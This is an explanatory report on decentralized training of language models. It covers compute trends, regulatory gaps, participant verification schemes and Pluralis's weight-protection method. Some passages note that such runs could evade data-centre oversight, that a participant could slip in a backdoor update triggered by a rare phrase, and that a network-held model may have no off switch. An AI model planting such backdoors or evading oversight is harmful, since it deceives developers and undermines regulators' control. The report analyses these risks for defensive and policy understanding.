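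Epoch AI doubted that the growth could last that long, based on the size of earlier networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to GPT-4's. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concluded that internet runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold but would not catch up with frontier runs this decade.

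Even this looks optimistic given the runs since then. Covenant-72B, which was still in training when Epoch AI published its forecast, used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had about 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than at the frontier. Pluralis-8B was much smaller. Four runs are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that the gap is closing. If frontier training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest models now take several thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

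Epoch AI also seems to have overestimated the size of Templar's network. It put the network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days. It took three months (6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes each), which implies a speed of about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, about 5,000 times slower than a frontier data centre. Epoch AI may have written 10¹⁷ for 10¹⁶. Its estimate that networks could grow at least 30-fold, with Folding@home as the lower reference point, fits the smaller number.

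The gap matters for any regulation that relies on monitoring large data centres. A frontier run needs a huge site, or several sites linked by dedicated fibre, and only a handful of companies can afford one. Governments can find these sites and regulate their owners. If thousands of scattered machines could do the same training, governments would have no large site to inspect and no single owner to hold responsible. Epoch AI therefore sees decentralized training as setting a lower limit on the models this kind of regulation can control, because any model that a network of volunteers can train may escape it.

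For now that limit is far below the frontier. It will rise even if the networks stop growing, because better algorithms and chips make it possible to train a more capable model on the same budget. So a regulator who cares about a fixed level of capability, rather than about the newest models, has less time than would be expected from the compute gap alone.

Most participants in the larger runs also used data-centre hardware, so their machines were not hidden. But servers with eight processors are commonly rented, and an inspector who found one would have no reason to suspect that it was part of a larger run. Finding a joint run would require information about what customers do with their machines or about the network that connects them. Psyche and Templar make this easy by coordinating their runs on public blockchains, but a group that wanted to hide its run could use the same training methods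 without a blockchain.

### What the groups did next

Nous has shifted its attention from networks for training models to Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant it released in February 2026. The agent remembers a user's projects, writes reusable instructions for itself and can run on models from many companies. Dina (2026) reports in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* that, by Nous's count, people have cloned the agent's code more than 24 million times. The October funding round is for a business version of the agent, and its investors include Nvidia, Microsoft's venture fund M12 and Samsung. The round valued Nous at $1.5 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal.

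Psyche seems to have become a side project, if Nous Research still uses it at all. Hermes 4.3 is the only model on the company's list of releases that is labelled as coming from Psyche. The two newer models are post-trained versions of existing models or specialised ones. The company's forum gained a section for Psyche's training runs in February 2026, so Nous had not abandoned the network by then.

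Arete-27B, which Nous released in November 2026, was probably not trained on Psyche. Nous made it by post-training an Alibaba model to remove the Chinese government's framing from its answers. Razzaq (2026), in *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B*, reports that Nous used AdamW, not Psyche's DisTrO, and trained on only about 53 million tokens. A single eight-processor server could do that in a few hours, so Nous had no reason to use a network. The release is therefore little evidence of whether Psyche still works, but it shows how far the company's current work is from pre-training on trillions of tokens.

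Prime Intellect has taken a similar path. After using scattered machines to post-train INTELLECT-2, it trained INTELLECT-3 in a centralized setting. Epoch AI says the INTELLECT-3 run was larger and thinks its success could lead to larger decentralized post-training runs.

Prime Intellect also supplies conventional computing power to others. The American company Arcee trained its small language model Trinity Nano Preview on a cluster of 512 H200 processors "powered by Prime Intellect", according to the model card. The model activates only 1 billion of its 6 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10²² operations, the same as INTELLECT-1's.

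Prime Intellect's newer products are for people who want to build with AI agents. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how the company's coding agent directed more than 2,000 other agents to rewrite its own software in two weeks. The agents worked in test environments hosted by Prime Intellect and used GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model that the company also hosts. According to the paper, the coding agent has been downloaded more than 300,000 times since August 2026.

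Covenant AI and Bittensor parted ways in 2026. SparseLoCo doesn't depend on a blockchain, so Covenant AI can use it elsewhere. But Covenant-72B's training ran on Subnet 3, one of Bittensor's separate marketplaces. Bittensor supplied the system for coordinating participants and a large community already willing to contribute hardware, and the community may be harder to replace than the software.

Pluralis has stayed closest to the original idea. It has published Agora's code and treats Pluralis-8B as a first demonstration of a system that could scale to much larger models. That run used the equivalent of 41 H100s, so Pluralis most needs more hardware.

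## Who may take part, who checks the work, and who gets the model?

A decentralized project can let strangers join the training, publish its code and data, or release the finished weights (another word for the model's parameters). These are separate choices, and a project that makes one of them need not make the others:

| Project | Who could join | Code and data | Finished weights |
|---|---|---|---|
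| Psyche, Consilience | approved participants | public | public checkpoint of the unfinished run |
| Prime Intellect, INTELLECT-1 | approved participants | public | public |
| Prime Intellect, INTELLECT-2 | anyone could write practice answers, but a trusted cluster did the training | public | public |
| Templar, Covenant-72B | anyone with about eight B200 processors | code and main dataset public | public, Apache licence |
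| Gensyn, RL Swarm | anyone | code public | each participant keeps its own model |
| Pluralis Research, Pluralis-8B | anyone with a suitable graphics card, up to 60 nodes at a time | public | no release announced |
| Google DeepMind, Decoupled DiLoCo | Google only | method published | not released |

Google has no outside participants to check. For the other groups, open entry is the hardest of the three to offer, because a stranger may claim payment for work they never did or quietly damage the model.

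### Checking by repeating the work

Nous Research screened the participants in Consilience. When it announced Psyche, it called screening a first phase and promised to let anyone join without approval over time. Anyone could read the code and follow the run on Solana, but doing so would not show whether participants did the work honestly.

To check whether nodes are honest, Nous proposed giving the same data to two nodes and comparing their results. Even honest results differ slightly because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum, and these differences build up over billions of operations. A node's message also depends on its own momentum, which in DeMo is different on every node, so two nodes may pick different components to send after training on the same text.

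Nous Research planned to judge similarity by three measures:

- The Jaccard index is the number of items two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. If two nodes each send 64 components and 56 are the same, the index is 56/72, or 0.78. It ignores the order and size of the values.
- The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between values. An attacker could keep the total unchanged by making some values more different and others less.
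- The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two lists differ, however large or small each difference is.

Ideally, a cheater who fools one measure would fail another. But if nodes send only signs, as Psyche allows, the Manhattan and Hamming distances become almost the same measure, because all differences are similar in size.

Setting the limit is the harder problem. A strict limit would expel honest nodes, while a loose one would let an attacker push the model slightly in the same direction at every step. When Nous launched Consilience, it had only a theoretical scheme and called a practical version "still an open problem". This is probably why it kept screening participants.

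Gensyn tries to make honest providers' results identical. Its Verde procedure, published in 2025, gives the same job to several providers. If their results differ, the providers compare saved states of the run to find the first step where they disagree. Each check halves the range of steps left to search, so a run of 1,000 steps takes about ten checks. The providers then find the first operation in that step where they disagree, and a referee recomputes only that operation. The procedure gives the right answer as long as at least one provider is honest.

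Verde works only if honest machines produce results that are identical to the last bit, so Gensyn wrote software that performs additions in the same order on different hardware, though it runs somewhat slower. An exact check of a Psyche node would need both this reproducibility and a copy of the node's momentum, which has as many entries as the model has parameters.

### Checking by results

In Templar's Gauntlet, a validator checks a participant's work without repeating it. The validator measures the model's loss on a small batch of text before and after applying the participant's pseudo-gradient, and the drop in loss is the participant's main score. To save time, the validator tests only some participants this way in each round and keeps a running ranking with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. All participants go through quicker checks, such as whether their copy of the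 model is up to date.

Gauntlet also checks for copying. Each participant is assigned its own data, and honest training should improve the model most on that data. If a pseudo-gradient improves the model more on random text, the participant probably copied it or trained on something else, and receives a negative score. The validator then selects the best contributions and rescales them relative to their median size, so that no single one dominates. Participants earn Bittensor tokens according to their scores.

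This takes less computation than repeating the training, and it doesn't require honest nodes to produce identical results. It does waste some work, since about three in ten submissions to Covenant-72B went unused, based on the averages that Lidin and colleagues report. A more serious weakness is that Gauntlet measures usefulness, not honesty. A participant could send an update that lowers the loss normally but also trains the model to misbehave when its input contains a rare phrase, and the loss test would probably miss it.

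Anyone could join Templar's Covenant-72B training run without approval, but they needed a server with about eight B200s, far beyond most people's means.

### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect opened its second large run, INTELLECT-2, to much cheaper hardware by using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program marks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-2* that generating the attempts, called rollouts, took about 4.5 times as much computation as updating the model.

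Rollouts suit scattered machines because each machine needs only a copy of the model and nothing from the other volunteers. Generating them also takes less memory than training because it needs no gradients or optimizer data. According to Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, four RTX 3090s (consumer graphics cards from 2020) were enough to help train the 32-billion-parameter model.

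The copy can be slightly out of date. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training with rollouts from a copy four steps old went as well as training with fresh ones.

Prime Intellect built three main programs for the run:

- PRIME-RL separates writing from training. Volunteers write rollouts while a trusted cluster updates the model, so neither has to stop for the other. In the main runs the rollouts came from a model two steps old.
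- SHARDCAST delivers each new version of the model. It cuts the 62-gigabyte file into pieces and sends them through relay servers, which pass on the first pieces before the rest arrive. Delivery took 14 minutes on average.
- TOPLOC checks that volunteers used the right model. While writing, a volunteer's machine records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations every 32 tokens. A validator runs the finished text through the model and compares the fingerprints.

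Checking a text can be up to 100 times faster than writing it, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but has to write them one at a time. The fingerprints still match despite the small differences between graphics cards that make checking hard for Psyche, but they can expose the use of a different model or a less precise version of the right one.

Other checks target other ways of cheating. A volunteer could save work by ending answers early, so the validator rejects an answer if the model gave its ending a probability below 10%. A volunteer could also write answers with a small model and use the large one only to make the fingerprints. This can be detected because the large model assigns very low probabilities to many of the small model's tokens. A formula based on the node's address and the training step selects the problems, so volunteers can't choose easy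 ones. Nodes that fail a check face a financial penalty and lose their place.

The training set contained 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming tasks. A correct answer earned 1 point and an incorrect one earned 0, minus 0.0003 points for each token above or below the requested length. An answer that was 1,000 tokens too long therefore lost 0.3 points. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 256 problems. The training method compares attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all the attempts succeed or all fail. Volunteers' machines kept generating attempts until there were enough problems with mixed results, which created more work that scattered machines could do.

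Jaghouar and colleagues give no total number of nodes. They thank 18 contributors of computing power by name, two of whom seem to be authors of the report. The starting point was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and the gains over it were small:

| Benchmark | Subject | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 24 | contest mathematics | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 25 | contest mathematics | 64.8 | 64.9 |
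| LiveCodeBench | programming | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The largest gain, on AIME 24, amounts to less than one of the test's 30 questions. The model also did not learn to keep to a requested length. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement. INTELLECT-2 is much better evidence that the system works than that it produces better models.

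A smaller experiment supports their explanation. Pluralis Research's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a similar arrangement, in which 14 Macs generated rollouts and a single B200 did the training. The model's first-try success rate on unseen problems rose from 29% to 63%. Each update was about 110 times smaller than the full model, which would speed up SHARDCAST's slow deliveries.

Volunteers in INTELLECT-2 supplied only text, which takes little compute to check. The trusted cluster did everything else, so volunteers never changed the model directly. This works well for reinforcement learning but doesn't carry over to pre-training, where volunteers would have to compute the gradients. Prime Intellect's software has since become a general tool. A later paper, *PRIME-RL*, presents it as a framework for anything from one machine to thousands of processors and demonstrates it on 24 H200s.

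Gensyn's RL Swarm has no shared model. Each participant trains its own small model by reinforcement learning, and the models learn from one another's answers. A dishonest participant can send bad answers but can't directly alter anyone else's model. RL Swarm therefore can't replace a run like Covenant-72B, in which participants build one model that none of them could train alone.

### Pluralis's gatekeeper

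Pluralis-8B, unlike INTELLECT-2, let people with consumer graphics cards take part in pre-training. Pluralis excluded nearly all data-centre cards to show that the system didn't need them. Volunteers also needed a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds.

A central service called the Authorizer decided who got in. It checked each machine's hardware, connection and software, and assigned it to a stage of the model. Demand far exceeded the 60 places available. Avraham and colleagues counted 612 internet addresses that asked to join, of which 208 got in, typically after several hours. The run's 330 nodes belonged to 176 operators.

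The Authorizer gives each admitted node a signed credential that other nodes can verify, and it can expel a node by refusing to renew that credential. Only Pluralis's own machines calculate the averages that keep the copies of each stage aligned. Pluralis doesn't routinely recompute volunteers' results, as Nous proposed, or test their effect on the loss, as Templar does. It relies partly on checking that each node runs unmodified software, which is hard to guarantee on a machine that someone else controls. A skilled saboteur might therefore find Pluralis's network easier to disrupt than Templar's.

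Pluralis has continued with open runs. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-parameter model from September 2026, trained on 62.4 billion tokens to test a new version of the system. By the usual formula for training compute, that run used about a fifth as much as Pluralis-8B. In the new version, nodes pass intermediate results directly to each other instead of through trainers.

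### A model that nobody can take home

Pluralis differs most from the other start-ups in what it wants to do with the finished weights. Alexander Long, its founder, doubts that volunteers will ever supply enough computing power for the largest models. *A Third Path* (Long, 2025) proposes to solve this by giving contributors a share in the model and paying them from its use.

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) proposes giving participants credentials to use the model in proportion to the computing power they supplied. This works only if nobody can copy the model. The paper explains that running a finished model in one data centre costs less than running it across a scattered network, so anyone with the full weights could undercut the network that paid for the training. It therefore proposes keeping the model divided among participants, even when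 it answers questions.

Dividing the model isn't enough to protect it, because an attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until it had held every stage. Suppose the attacker controls a share *p* of the nodes, and the network has *S* stages with *R* copies of each. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) estimate that the chance of collecting every stage within *T* time steps is about (*pRT*)ˢ. With 1% of the nodes and ten copies per stage, *pRT* reaches 1 after ten steps, so the attack would soon succeed.

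Their defence is to keep changing the weights so that pieces from different times don't fit together. In the simplest case, one stage ends with a matrix *V* and the next begins with a matrix *U*, and only their product affects the model's output. The network picks a random invertible matrix *M*, replaces *V* with *VM* and *U* with *M⁻¹U*, and discards *M*. The product is still *VU*. For example, if the matrices were single numbers, with *V* = 2, *U* = 3 and *M* = 5, the new values would be 10 and 0.6. These still multiply to 6, but an attacker who combined the old 2 with the new 0.6 would get 1.2.

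The attacker now has to hold all the stages at nearly the same time, which lowers the chance of success to about (*T* − 2)(3*pR*)ˢ. This chance falls steeply as the number of stages grows. In the same example with seven stages, as in Pluralis-8B, the attacker has a chance of about 1 in 4,600 each time the weights change. If they change every 30 seconds, the attack will probably succeed within two days. With 30 stages, the chance over a year is less than one in a billion. The method therefore suits very large models better than those Pluralis has trained so far.

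Long and colleagues tested the method on models of about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, the models' predictions were practically the same, and a change every 30 seconds slowed their answers by 3%. Attackers who tried to retrain mismatched pieces into a working model needed at least 60% of the tokens required to train one from scratch. That is a strong deterrent if training costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But the method doesn't stop customers from training a cheaper imitation on the model's answers.

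Pluralis-8B only partly tested this idea. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the complete weights, but Pluralis ran machines in all seven stages and stored their checkpoints, so it must have had access to the whole model. Pluralis has published Agora's code, but the report on the run does not announce a release of the weights.

By contrast, Templar released Covenant-72B under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Templar can give the model away because Bittensor pays participants in its own tokens. But the value of those tokens depends on the market, not on whether anyone uses the model, so this may be an unreliable way to fund much larger runs. Pluralis plans to tie payment to use, but it hasn't yet shown that a model trained this way can earn money.

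Open weights also let outsiders examine a model. Lidin and colleagues could test Consilience and INTELLECT-1 only because Nous and Prime Intellect had published the weights. Public code and data show how a model was trained, but without the weights, outsiders would have to repeat the training to study its internal workings, and few could afford to. That casts doubt on Long's argument that open training with hidden weights offers "far stronger auditability" than releasing only the final weights.

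Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and its developer can't recall it. A network that instead controls access could enforce rules on use, but if it has no single operator, no one party can shut it down. This is the "No-Off Problem" in the 2024 paper's title.
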